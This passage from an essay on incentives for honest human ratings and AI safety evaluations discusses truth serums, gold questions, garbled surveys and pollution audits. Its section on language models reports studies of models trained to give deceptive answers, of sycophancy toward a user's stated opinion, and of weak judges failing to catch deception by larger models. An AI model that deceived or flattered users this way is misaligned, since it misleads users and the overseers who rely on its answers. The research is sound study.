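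*How Humans Help LLMs* finds that paying in proportion to the average score works better than a pass mark. The paper measures how much the company loses because it can't observe quality directly. With a pass mark, the loss shrinks at the same slow rate of 1/√(n log n). With proportional pay, it shrinks at a rate of 1/n, which no contract can beat. If these long-run rates already held for small numbers, going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with a pass mark, and to 25% with proportional pay.

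In both papers, a rater who stops caring gives noisier labels, as if flipping a coin on some questions. Neither paper models a rater who works hard to give the answer the client would like.

Liu and colleagues also draw practical advice from their model. Gold questions should have answers that are certain, because a question on which sensible people split evenly can't be used to tell whether a rater thought or guessed. They should also resemble ordinary questions, or raters may behave differently on them. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since raters can game a small set more easily.

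They tried this advice on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Some gold questions were ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear answer, while others were obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and this gap was wider when the gold questions looked ordinary. Ordinary-looking gold questions therefore identified reliable annotators better, though the comparison can't show that they made anyone more reliable.

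### When the superior writes the answer key

Suppose the answer key for 50 gold questions has 10 wrong answers because the reviewer who wrote it preferred the friendlier response to the correct one in those cases. A rater who always gives the correct answer scores 40, while a rater who ignores correctness but predicts the reviewer's choice nine times out of ten scores 45. If raters need 42 to earn a bonus, only the second rater gets it, and a larger bonus would give the first rater a stronger reason to learn to predict the reviewer's choices.

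Paying workers when the task owner approves their work has the same weakness. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* warns that workers and task owners may be able to manipulate such payments, and that the owner may not know the task well enough to judge the work.

Automating the choice of gold questions doesn't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select the comparisons where its confidence was highest. On most of six datasets, the model's prediction matched the human label for over 90% of the top tenth by confidence. But a reward model trained on deferential labels may be most confident where the cue was strongest. In the canal example, with a friendliness cue worth 3 units, the model would assign 88% probability to the wrong answer, whereas with honest labels it would assign only 73% to the right one. The pair would therefore be more likely to become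 a gold question with the wrong answer than with the right one, and comparing the model with the human labels would not expose the mistake.

Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the candidates. This should work if the experts check facts against a reference source and don't know which responses the reviewer likes. They also need to keep some questions where the correct answer goes against the reviewer's taste. But no expert can write an answer key for a question that nobody has yet answered, such as whether a new model is safe.

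### Prelec's truth serum

When the true answer is unknown, *peer prediction* rules set each person's payment by comparing their report with other people's. The simplest rule pays two raters whenever they agree, which gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them.

For example, suppose raters must judge whether an AI model is safe. They start out thinking it is equally likely to be a risky kind, which half of all raters would privately judge unsafe, or a mild kind, which only a tenth would. A rater who judges the model unsafe now thinks the risky kind is five times as likely as the mild kind, and expects about 43% of colleagues to share that judgement. If the company pays raters for agreeing with colleagues, this rater does better to answer "safe", the answer they expect from the other 57%.

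In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a remedy called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. A rater who gives answer k then earns

score = log(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of raters who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions of that share. The first part is positive if the rater's answer is more common than people predicted. The second part sums over all possible answers j, where p_j is this rater's prediction of the share who gave answer j. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

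If 30% of raters answer "unsafe" when raters predicted 15%, each of them earns log 2, or about 0.69. The 70% who answer "safe", against a predicted 85%, each earn log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The minority answer pays better because it was more common than predicted. If all the raters predicted exactly 15%, each also loses 0.07 for the inaccurate prediction. The scores then add up to zero, so in effect the raters compete for a fixed pot of money.

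The serum relies on people sensibly treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the example, a rater who judged the model unsafe expects 43% of colleagues to agree, while one who judged it safe expects only 24% to say "unsafe". The average prediction will lie between these figures, so the first rater expects "unsafe" to be more common than people predict. In a large, honest group, that rater's expected score on the first part is about 0.20 for answering "unsafe" and −0.19 for answering "safe". For a rater who judged the model safe, it is 0.03 for answering "safe" and −0.45 for answering "unsafe".

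Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, which means no rater can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest. The company doesn't need to know the right answer or what raters believed at the start. But the raters must start with the same beliefs, and their judgements must be independent except for the AI model's influence on them. People with different judgements must also expect different answers from their colleagues. The group must be large, and raters must care only about their scores.

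If some raters copy a reviewer who is known to like the answer "safe", they undermine the result. The table gives the expected payment for a rater who privately judged the model unsafe and holds the same beliefs as before. It leaves out the second part of the score, which doesn't depend on the rater's answer in a large group.

| Behaviour of the other raters | Payment for "unsafe" | Payment for "safe" |
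|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Half copy the reviewer, and everyone's predictions allow for this | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Half copy the reviewer, and nobody's predictions allow for this | −0.49 | 0.16 |

The serum still works if raters know how deferential their colleagues are. If they underestimate that deference, "safe" turns out to be more common than they predicted, and the serum pays people for copying the reviewer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) proves a general version of the second row for large groups and describes the problem in the third. It also notes that if everyone gives the favoured answer and confidently predicts that others will too, everyone scores zero. Any small favour from the reviewer is then enough to keep them giving that answer.

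### Why following a cue can pay more than honesty

Asking raters for predictions is awkward, so a company might prefer to count how often raters agree and correct for the agreement that would occur anyway. Suppose half of the AI models are safe and each rater's private judgement is right 70% of the time. Two honest raters agree 58% of the time, since both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, while two raters who follow the same visible cue always agree.

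The correction subtracts how often the two raters agree when they judge different items. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a payment of this kind in 2013. It removes the reward for giving the same answer every time, but not for following a cue that changes from item to item.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
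| Always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Follow a cue that favours "safe" on half the items | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

When all raters follow the cue, they earn more than six times as much as when all are honest, even if the cue has nothing to do with the truth. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because a rater whose colleagues are all honest would gain nothing by following such a cue, but it is a fragile one. If a fraction f of colleagues follow the cue, an honest rater earns 0.08 × (1 − f) on average and a follower earns 0.5 × f, so following pays more once f exceeds about 14%.

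If the cue is more accurate than the raters, honesty isn't an equilibrium. Suppose the reviewer's opinion is right 75% of the time. A rater who copies it agrees with an honest colleague on 60% of items and earns 0.10, more than the 0.08 for reporting their own judgement. The reviewer's opinion may even be that rater's best guess at the truth, but copying it gives the client no second opinion.

A company that knows about the cue can correct for it by subtracting only the agreement across items where the cue pointed the same way. Two raters who follow the cue would then agree 100% of the time both on the same item and across the comparison items, so they would earn nothing. Two honest raters would still earn 0.08 if the cue was uninformative. The company can't do this for a cue it hasn't noticed, such as a remark a reviewer made in a chat.

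### A bonus for uncommon answers

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes another scheme, which pays a rater only for matching a randomly chosen colleague and doesn't ask for predictions. It divides the payment by the matching answer's share of past answers. If 85% of past answers were "safe", matching on "safe" pays 1/0.85, or about 1.2, and matching on "unsafe" pays 1/0.15, or about 6.7. A rater who judges a model unsafe and thinks 40% of colleagues will say "unsafe" then expects about 2.7 for answering "unsafe" and about 0.7 for answering "safe".

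Honesty is an equilibrium here if a rater's own judgement increases the share of colleagues they expect to give the same answer by a larger proportion than the share they expect to give any other answer. In the example, the rater's estimate for "unsafe" rises from 15% to 40%. No payment rule based only on raters' answers can make honesty an equilibrium for every possible set of beliefs. The raters could also earn more by all agreeing to say "unsafe" whatever they see. The theory excludes this by assuming that people take part only once and don't collude. Those assumptions fit poorly with raters who have shared a chat channel for months. In simulations of people reporting air pollution, a majority had to collude to game the scheme. But if raters know a reviewer's taste, a majority could match their answers to it without colluding.

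Earlier experiments found that paying for agreement improves accuracy. For example, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* tested several methods, including appeals to do the right thing and rewards and penalties for accuracy and agreement. It found that the incentives worked better than the appeals. But in most such experiments the possible answers were about equally common, so workers had no obvious answer to fall back on.

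In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) deliberately gave some workers such an answer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd, which showed 34 of them. Some workers read that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image, others read that the average was 34, and the rest received no hint. Each combination of hint and payment had 100 tasks, half in the morning and half in the evening. The table gives the difference between the workers' average count and the true number.

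| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, no bonus | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for "a reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for matching another worker | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 cent, plus 1 for a match near the stated average or 6 for a match elsewhere | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Simplified Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

The larger bonus for uncommon answers, a simple version of the peer truth serum, cut the error caused by the misleading hint from 5.6 to 0.8. Simple matching cut it to 3.3, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The vague bonus for a "reasonable" count, perhaps the most like a reviewer's approval, did worse than no bonus in every column. The Bayesian truth serum did worst with the misleading hint, apparently because it confused people. The share of workers who found the task difficult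 rose from 9% to 28.5%.

These results probably overstate what the bonus achieved. The researchers ran the payment schemes in separate batches instead of assigning workers at random, so each scheme may have attracted different kinds of people. When they repeated the no-bonus version, paying 1 cent instead of 5, the error with the misleading hint fell from 5.6 to 2.8, although workers still gained nothing by being accurate. The difference between the bonus for uncommon answers and simple matching also fell just short of statistical significance.

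The misleading number was also an imperfect stand-in for a superior's wish. If workers had been trying to give the requester the expected number, their answers might have clustered at 60, but they only shifted towards it. This looks more like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just read. The researchers also had to know the likely bias in advance to decide which answers would earn the larger bonus. Offering six times as much for answers away from the average may have hinted that the average was wrong. The offer didn't seem to do harm when the average was right, since the error was 2.2 with the bonus and 2.9 without it.

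### Truth serums for language models

In 2026 researchers began to use these payment rules as training rewards for AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer the same question at length. A separate, often much weaker model then estimated the probability of one model's answer twice, before and after seeing another model's. An answer scored well if seeing it made the other answer easier to predict. An answer that raised the estimated probability from 10% to 20%, for instance, scored log 2.

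The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, AI judges were worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

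How well a model's average score tracked its accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deceptive answers also outscored honest ones if enough models gave them. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, this happened when two or three models were deceptive, but honest answers scored higher when only one was. A much smaller predictor gave better results, though they were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

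Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce model sycophancy. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion that could sway the model's answer. In training, a 3-billion-parameter model answered each question 64 times and predicted how often "true" would come up. The researchers scored the 64 responses against one another as if they came from 64 people. On the test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

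The same training worked less well on four other models. On the true-or-false questions, three of them showed no significant change. The researchers chose the fourth model's final version by hand because the automatic rule had selected one that always gave the same answer. On a second test, in which the user pushed back over several turns, three of the five models improved significantly. Each result comes from a single training run. Ordinary training on examples with correct answers reduced the first model's changed answers to 1%, using about one-eightieth of the computing power.

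It also isn't clear why the method worked. Rewarding only the predictions should in theory give no reason to prefer one answer over another, yet it reduced the changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full score. The peer truth serum worked about as well as Prelec's, while two other schemes with stronger guarantees of honesty for small groups did not produce a significant improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the two serums did better because they give an extra reward for rarer answers, but they point out that the two unsuccessful schemes also give much noisier scores.

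These experiments provide little evidence about employees. Training changes a model directly, so the model doesn't have to understand the payment rule, whereas the workers on Mechanical Turk found Prelec's version confusing. The 64 responses came from one model, so they started from the same beliefs, as the theory requires, and there was no communication between them. The sycophancy experiment does resemble a workplace in one respect, because the model saw the same opinion before every response and could have copied it. But nothing in this training rewarded the model for agreeing with the user, while a rater who disagrees with a reviewer may lose income that isn't controlled by a truth serum.

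### Raters who want to steer the model

Some researchers study raters who misreport because they want to influence the finished AI model. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes a setup, proposed by Hao and Duan in 2024, in which raters misstate their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests, and the company tries to learn over many rounds which rater is most accurate. Work on *strategyproof* RLHF aims to combine feedback so that nobody can bring the finished model closer to their own wishes by misreporting.

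Suppose five raters say how warm a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their sincere answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the company uses the average, the result is 5.4, but the rater who wants 6 can raise it to exactly 6 by claiming to want 9. If the company uses the median, the middle answer, the result stays at 5 even if that rater exaggerates. In this simple case the median is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can get a result closer to what they want by lying.

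Taking the median of the raters' scores doesn't correct for deference. If the reviewer likes very warm chatbots and three of the five raters answer 8 to please her, the median is 8. Those raters may not care how the chatbot turns out, in which case removing their influence over it wouldn't change their answers. Deference also calls for a different remedy than attempts to steer the chatbot. A company worried about steering might want a named reviewer to look closely at unusual labels, but this would give deferential raters another reason to avoid giving such labels.

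### How large a bonus would have to be

For the matching schemes, Faltings and colleagues require that the bonus, multiplied by how much honesty raises the chance of earning it, at least make up for the rater's effort. For a rater who fears a superior, this product must also make up for the risk of losing work.

Suppose losing the job would cost a rater $2,000 in wages before they found another, and each label that displeases the reviewer raises the chance of losing it by one in a thousand. An honest but unwelcome label then costs the rater $2 on average, more than the $1.50 they earn for five minutes' work at $18 an hour.

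Under the rule that subtracts agreement across items, honesty earns 0.08 points more than following an uninformative cue if everyone else is honest. A point must therefore be worth at least $25 to cover the $2. On any one label, the rater could gain $25, lose $25 or get nothing, and many people would refuse that gamble for an average gain of $2. Spreading the payment over hundreds of labels would reduce the risk, but the company would still have to offer the payment on every label because it doesn't know which ones the rater is tempted to change. For 20,000 labels a month, this would cost about $40,000. Expert rechecks of all of them at $3 each would cost $60,000 but would also correct the labels.

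The bonus needed to make honesty worthwhile rises steeply if some raters already defer. When 10% of colleagues follow the cue, an honest answer earns only about 0.02 points more than following it, so each point must pay about $91. When more than 14% follow the cue, honesty earns less than following it, so no bonus is large enough, and a bigger one strengthens the incentive to follow.

Gold questions avoid this problem because their answers don't depend on colleagues. Suppose one label in twenty is a disguised gold question whose correct answer goes against the reviewer's taste. Suppose also that an honest rater gets it right 90% of the time and a deferential one 10%. A bonus of $50 for each correct gold answer would cover the $2. The average cost would be $2.25 per label, slightly more than with the matching scheme, but the bonus would still work if most raters were deferential.

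These calculations all assume that the reviewer reacts to a label the same way regardless of the bonus. As with an integrity contract, the scheme fails if she later uses the honest answers against the people who gave them. The experiments do not show how raters would weigh that threat. A few cents may have been enough to overcome the influence of a misleading number on Mechanical Turk workers, but those workers were not risking a job by disagreeing with it.

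An evaluator at an AI company has more to lose. If a frank safety report made a promotion worth $50,000 two percentage points less likely, it would cost the evaluator $1,000 on average. Perhaps only two or three colleagues would have tested the same AI model, far too few for Prelec's serum. Qiu and colleagues' method can compare written answers from as few as two sources, so a company could try it on evaluators' reports. But if two evaluators softened their reports in the same way after the same meeting, each report would make the other easier to predict, and the company could end up paying both evaluators for the softening.

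## Anonymity, independent appointment and repeat checks

A bonus for honesty has to outweigh any punishment a superior can impose. A company can also make honest reports harder to punish by hiding who wrote them or by removing the superior's control over reporters' pay and appointments. Survey researchers, economists and the Italian government have tried versions of these methods. None of the experiments below involved people who judge AI systems, so the findings apply to raters and evaluators only by analogy. The dollar figures for AI work are invented.

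### Questions that hide the answer

Few raters would admit to a labelling contractor that they shaded a rating last month to please a reviewer. A contractor that wants to know how many did can use *randomised response*, a method the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 that lets raters answer without confessing. Each rater privately draws a card. 70% of the cards read "I shaded a rating last month", and the other 30% read "I did not shade a rating last month". The rater says only whether the statement is true, and nobody else sees the card.

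A "yes" can now come from a rater who shaded or from one who didn't. If a share s of raters shaded, the share who say "yes" is

0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4 × s

If 42% say "yes", then s is 0.12/0.4, or 30%. The contractor learns how common shading is without learning who did it. The protection is only partial, because a rater who says "yes" has a 50% chance of having shaded, compared with 30% for a rater chosen at random.

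The cards also make the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 38%, compared with 27% to 33% if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. The contractor would need about seven times as many raters to get the same precision with the cards.

A *list experiment* hides each rater's answer in a count. Half the raters see four harmless statements, such as "I drink coffee while I work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I shaded a rating last month". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of raters shaded a rating. The estimate is still imprecise. With 500 raters in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 42%. A rater for whom all five statements are true also reveals the shading by answering "five".

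Both methods therefore reduce bias but add noise, as Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) explain in comparing 30 years of list experiments with direct questions. The added noise can outweigh the reduction in bias. In *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2013) tested randomised response in a laboratory. People told the truth significantly more often, but the experimenters learned less overall.

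Researchers can seldom check whether indirect methods produce truer answers, because they seldom know the truth. *More is not always better* points out that most studies only compare an indirect method with direct questions and treat a higher rate of embarrassing answers as more honest. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) instead asked people how they had voted in an anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi and compared the answers with the official result. The indirect methods came closer to it than direct questions did, and randomised response was among the least biased, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

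Studies of randomised response have had mixed results. *Controlling social desirability bias* cites a meta-analysis in which it did better than direct questions, but also studies in which it made no difference or gave lower or even negative estimates. Careless answers can also be mistaken for honest ones, a concern that Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) set out to test in *More than random responding*. Suppose 5% of raters shaded, but a fifth of all raters ignored the cards and answered at random. The share of "yes" answers would rise from 32% to about 36%, and the contractor would conclude that 14% had shaded.

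In the experiment reported in *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) came closer to the problem of pleasing a superior by telling people to make a good impression. They asked 1,946 students about a sensitive driving habit. Some answered directly, while others used a newer variant of Warner's method, in which people get a sensitive and a harmless question together and say only whether their two answers are the same. Instructions to "fake good" badly distorted the direct answers but did not change the estimates from the other method. However, the students had no employer who might work out what they had said.

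### Letting the survey add the noise

Randomised response has a particular weakness in a workplace. An innocent rater who draws the card "I did not shade a rating" has to say "yes", which looks slightly incriminating, so a nervous one will say "no" instead. If every innocent rater does this, only guilty raters still say "yes". Saying "yes" then becomes a confession, so the guilty raters stop saying it too. This also explains the negative estimates. The share of "yes" answers should never fall below 30%, and if it is 26%, the formula implies that minus 10% of raters shaded.

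Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, show that in theory randomised response is no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation. It worked better than predicted in their laboratory. But the paper's 2019 version concluded that organisations can't use it systematically, because players who could learn from others' experience eventually behaved as the theory predicts.

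In their alternative, *hard garbling*, the survey system, rather than the respondent, changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. Someone who says "yes" can always say the system changed their answer, and frightened colleagues can't remove that protection by refusing to cooperate.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For a randomly chosen group, the system recorded a "yes" for two in every ten workers whatever they said, and the interviewer explained this beforehand. The researchers could still recover the real rate, because they knew how many answers the system had changed:

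real share = (recorded share − 0.2)/0.8

Under direct questioning, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised these figures by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points, so reports of physical and sexual harassment roughly quadrupled. Neither leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor nor starting the interview with friendly conversation made a significant difference. Promising anonymity by collecting fewer details may therefore do little to encourage reports from people who expect their boss to find out anyway.

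Nobody could verify these reports, so the researchers had to assume that workers were not inventing harassment. In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiment, false accusations did bias the results slightly. The interviewers also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance, rather than the garbling, may explain some of the increase. A registered follow-up, AEA RCT Registry's *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, is designed to compare higher and lower rates of garbling, which should help to separate the effect of the garbling from that of the reassurance.

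A labelling contractor could copy the method cheaply. Suppose an outside firm asks 500 raters whether they changed a label last month because of what a reviewer might think, and changes one "no" in five to a "yes". If 36% of the recorded answers are "yes", the real share is 20%, give or take about five points. Two minutes of each rater's time at $18 an hour would cost $300. But the raters have to trust the firm to garble the answers as promised. In Bangladesh one interviewer didn't follow the procedure, and the researchers threw out all 101 of that interviewer's surveys. The contractor would also learn only how many raters change their labels, and couldn't find or correct those labels. The survey would miss raters who have absorbed a reviewer's taste without noticing, because they would truthfully answer "no".

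### The pollution audits of Gujarat

To get more truthful reports, an organisation has to change what happens to the people who write them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best experiment on this, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Control factories in the study paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

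The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions to a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges did *back-checks*, unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so average pay stayed the same.

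Near the end of the second year, the same colleges back-checked a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 73% of these factories were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for airborne particles, and that only 7% were above it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the law. A reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a spotless one, and auditors could write it down without measuring anything.

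The new system cut these false readings by 80%, but auditors working under it still put 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system than in those under the old one. Some of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and the gap shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers reduce the influence of the most extreme readings. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the pollution limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit, as it mostly threatened closure or cut off utilities when a factory exceeded the limit many times over. More accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act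 on them.

More scrutiny alone had much less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a parallel experiment in which the regulator increased its own inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly.

### The same auditors under two systems

The same audit firms reported differently depending on who appointed and paid them, so the new system probably did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at factories that had hired them directly. This also makes it unlikely that the larger fee helped by giving auditors more resources, since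 they could have spent the extra money on better work everywhere. The result is less certain when the researchers compare these firms' readings directly with back-checks, because there were far fewer back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most parts of the new system together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they doubt that some would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the money and go on inventing numbers, or hand part of it back to the factory. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors known to be lenient would still attract business. The only separate evidence is for the accuracy bonus, which started a year later than the rest. When it began, reported pollution at factories under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But all the auditors in that system got the bonus at once, so something else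 that changed in the new year could explain part of the rise.

The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory, including some of the factories' own spending on cleaner equipment. They estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300 per factory. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether the system would get worse over time, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

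### Independent appointment without a back-check

Italy later tried random appointment on a national scale, without Gujarat's back-checks or bonuses. Until 2012, Italian municipalities chose the auditors who reviewed their budgets. A reform then replaced their choice with a computerised draw, starting in each municipality when its current auditor's term ended. Economists could therefore compare municipalities that switched early with those that switched later.

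Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%. Municipalities' surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, largely because they collected more property tax. The effects came mainly from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

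Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and more municipalities showed signs of financial distress. They read this as good news too, because they think the independent auditors stopped hiding the bad figures. To support this, they tested whether the first digits in municipal accounts followed the pattern usual in unmanipulated figures. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy fitted the pattern better, but the fit for the country as a whole did not change.

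The two studies measured surpluses differently and used different municipalities for comparison, which may explain why they disagree. But either result could be presented as a success because nobody had made a repeat check to measure the true surplus. A rising surplus may mean better budgeting or better concealment, and a falling one may mean worse budgeting or less concealment. In 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees, which the reform had taken away.

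The bunching in Gujarat suggests a test that needs no back-checks. Someone could look across many AI evaluation reports for an unusual number of results just short of the threshold that would delay a release. A single case, such as Anthropic's statement about its research speed-up, can't show such a pattern. Even a clear cluster could be innocent, because developers may add safeguards until a model just passes. In Gujarat, it took the back-checks to rule out the equivalent explanation, that factories were cleaning up just enough to stay legal.

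### Weakening the reviewer's hold on a rater

For factual labels, a labelling company can come close to the Gujarat system. Its equivalent of a back-check is blind relabelling, where an expert relabels a random fifth of the items without seeing the first label or the reviewer's comments. If the company produces 20,000 labels a month, relabelling 4,000 of them at $3 each costs $12,000. The company can then pay raters for accuracy, but how much it must pay depends on how much the reviewer can hurt them.

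In the earlier example, an honest but unwelcome label costs the rater $2 on average, because it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the job. If an expert checks one label in five, and confirms 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the shaded ones, a bonus of $12.50 per confirmed label just covers the $2. The bonuses come to $45,000 a month and the whole scheme to $57,000, nearly as much as the $60,000 it would cost to have experts recheck every label.

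If the company also takes hiring and firing decisions away from reviewers, and the chance of losing the job falls to one in ten thousand, the honest label costs the rater only 20 cents. A bonus of $1.25 is then enough, and the scheme costs $16,500. Checks cost much less when a superior has little power over the rater, which fits Duflo and colleagues' suspicion that the parts of their system needed each other.

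Reviewers would still correct labels, but a separate team would decide who stays, using only scores on gold questions and expert checks. The drawback is that the company would keep bad raters longer. If a careless rater produces 100 labels a day at $1.50 each, and the separate team takes ten more working days to notice, the delay costs $1,500. The separation can also fail without anyone noticing, if a reviewer mentions a "difficult" rater to a friend on the other team. Raters will also start to wonder what the new team likes. That does no harm if the team rewards answers that an expert has verified, but otherwise raters will fit their labels to the new team's preferences instead of the reviewers'.

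A cheaper measure is to hide the client's preference from raters. The company can keep the client's name out of the task, conceal which response came from the client's own model, and return a correction on a factual label only with a source attached. Raters need some of the coaching they lose this way, on matters such as tone, so the written guidelines should still cover those matters. If this measure fails, it will probably be because raters infer the preference from the labels returned to them. A randomised-cue test would show how much of the preference still reaches them.

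Blind relabelling is much less useful when there is no fact to check, for example when raters choose the more helpful of two pieces of advice. If a second group with a different superior prefers different answers, the client learns that the superior probably matters, but not which group is right. If both groups have learned the same client's taste, they will agree, and the check will find nothing wrong. In Gujarat, the back-checkers used the same methods as the auditors but didn't share their reason to want a low reading. A second group of raters is similarly free of the first group's incentive only if the client has kept its preferences from them too.

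### Appointing and protecting safety evaluators

An AI company can't hide from its own evaluators that it wants to release its new model, but it can sometimes hide which result would cause trouble. A manager could give evaluators transcripts from three models (the new one, last year's and a competitor's), with the names removed and in random order, and have them grade all three before learning which was which. This triples the work, and people who know the models well may recognise their style. But it also gives the manager a crude back-check, because she already has a settled verdict on last year's model and can see whether the evaluators reach it again.

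A second team could also repeat a random selection of the tests from the first team's notes. This would catch a false figure and probably an omitted test, but not softened wording. It also can't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because two teams can agree on every measurement and still disagree about that.

The closest copy of Gujarat's audit scheme would have AI developers pay into a central pool. An independent body would then assign outside evaluators to them at random and pay a fixed fee. But evaluators may depend on developers for access rather than money. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic and still needed the company's permission to see anything. A factory in Gujarat could not turn away its assigned auditor, and AI evaluators would need a similar right of entry, presumably in law.

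Random assignment also wastes knowledge. Suppose an assessment takes 11 weeks and a newcomer spends three of them learning the company's systems. Assigning someone new each time loses 27% of the working time. If the same evaluator stays for four assessments, the loss falls to 7%, but friendships have more time to form. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. The shortage of evaluators is a more basic difficulty. Gujarat had more willing auditors than places for them, while few organisations can test an advanced AI model, and several of those have friends in the industry. The body that runs the pool would also become the evaluators' new superior. It couldn't easily check their conclusions, so evaluators might start to guess whether it preferred alarming or soothing reports.

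Protected dissent would let an evaluator inside a company attach a disagreement to a report. Managers could not edit or remove the disagreement, and they would be forbidden to punish its author. This would add little burden apart from delays when the dissent is wrong. But in a team of three evaluators, everyone will know who wrote the dissent, and quiet retaliation would still be hard to prove.

Garbling protects reporters, but it adds false reports, which are hard to accept in safety warnings. If 5 of 100 evaluators have a real concern and the system changes one "no" in five to a "yes", the company receives 24 warnings, 19 of them false. It can estimate that about 5% of its evaluators are worried, but it would have to investigate all 24 warnings to learn what the real concerns are. A system also cannot invent a plausible written objection for someone who has none.

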